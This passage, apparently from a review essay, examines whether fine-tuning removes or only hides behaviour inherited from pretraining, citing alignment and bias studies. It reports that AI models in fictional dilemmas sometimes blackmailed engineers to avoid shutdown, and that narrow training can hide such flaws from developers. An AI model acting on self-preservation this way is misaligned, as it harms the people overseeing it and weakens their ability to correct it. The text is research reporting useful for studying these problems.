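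Anthropic had a similar coverage problem with its own models. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause in Claude 4 was a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model used tools and acted on its own. They suggest that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which included many stories about dangerous AI. In one test the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

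The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved across three types of dilemma.

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model discussing its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
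| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test, but adding the reasons behind the actions had a large effect. Driving logs have the same weakness because they also leave out the reasons.

The advice data are the best evidence that alignment training can generalise, because the user faces the dilemma and the model takes no action. The model trained on advice also did better on a broad automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas. But the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% without a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

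The same experiments contain evidence against broad generalisation. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Such training can therefore hide a flaw from the developer while leaving most of it in place.

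The researchers also tried to change what the model falls back on. They trained it on documents about Anthropic's values and on invented stories about AI systems that behave well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had been trained on different documents beforehand. Fine-tuning examples are usually compatible with several sets of values, and earlier training seems to influence which set the model adopts.

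All of this comes from Anthropic's own tests of older models in fictional situations. A model that behaves well in fictional situations might behave differently in real ones.

### Removed or only hidden

Some researchers argue that fine-tuning leaves a model's inherited behaviour intact underneath. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning added only a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, or reward training mostly taught a model when to use skills it already had. Yahia and colleagues found something similar for stereotypes. After they disrupted a fine-tuned model's processing of a sentence, patching in activations from the pretrained version restored the stereotyped preference about as well as patching in the fine-tuned model's own. The two versions therefore seem to represent the stereotype in the same way.

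*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and produces a different policy, rather than adding a detachable filter to a neutral core. The formula for reward training partly supports both views. The new policy behaves differently, but it is the old policy multiplied by a factor, and a later reward with the opposite sort of sign could undo the change. Later training could recover any behavior whose probability is above zero, and with a finite reward and a positive $\beta$, training never reduces a positive probability to zero.

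Behaviour that fine-tuning suppresses can come back. Lee and colleagues found that a little retraining often revived suppressed abilities, so in those cases fine-tuning had only hidden them. In *Imprinting*, preference training narrowed the gap between the students of different teachers without closing it. By contrast, the improvements from Kutasov and colleagues' documents lasted through later reward training, though this was a fairly mild test because that training was not designed to reverse them.

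For some purposes, it does not matter what remains inside the system after fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues' car had fewer crashes in scenes it had not trained on, and Nam and colleagues' robots stopped moving slowly. In both cases the reward measured the fault directly, and the system could practise in a simulator until the fault became rare. The usual feedback did not measure hidden dialect prejudice, so models had no comparable way to practise until it became rare. Kondapally and colleagues did train against it, but only for one way of asking the question.

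Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers should tackle bias during pretraining instead, but their experiments suggest this will be hard to do precisely. They compared models whose developers had left out one source of text at a time. Leaving out Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on two benchmarks but moved racial bias in opposite directions on the same two.
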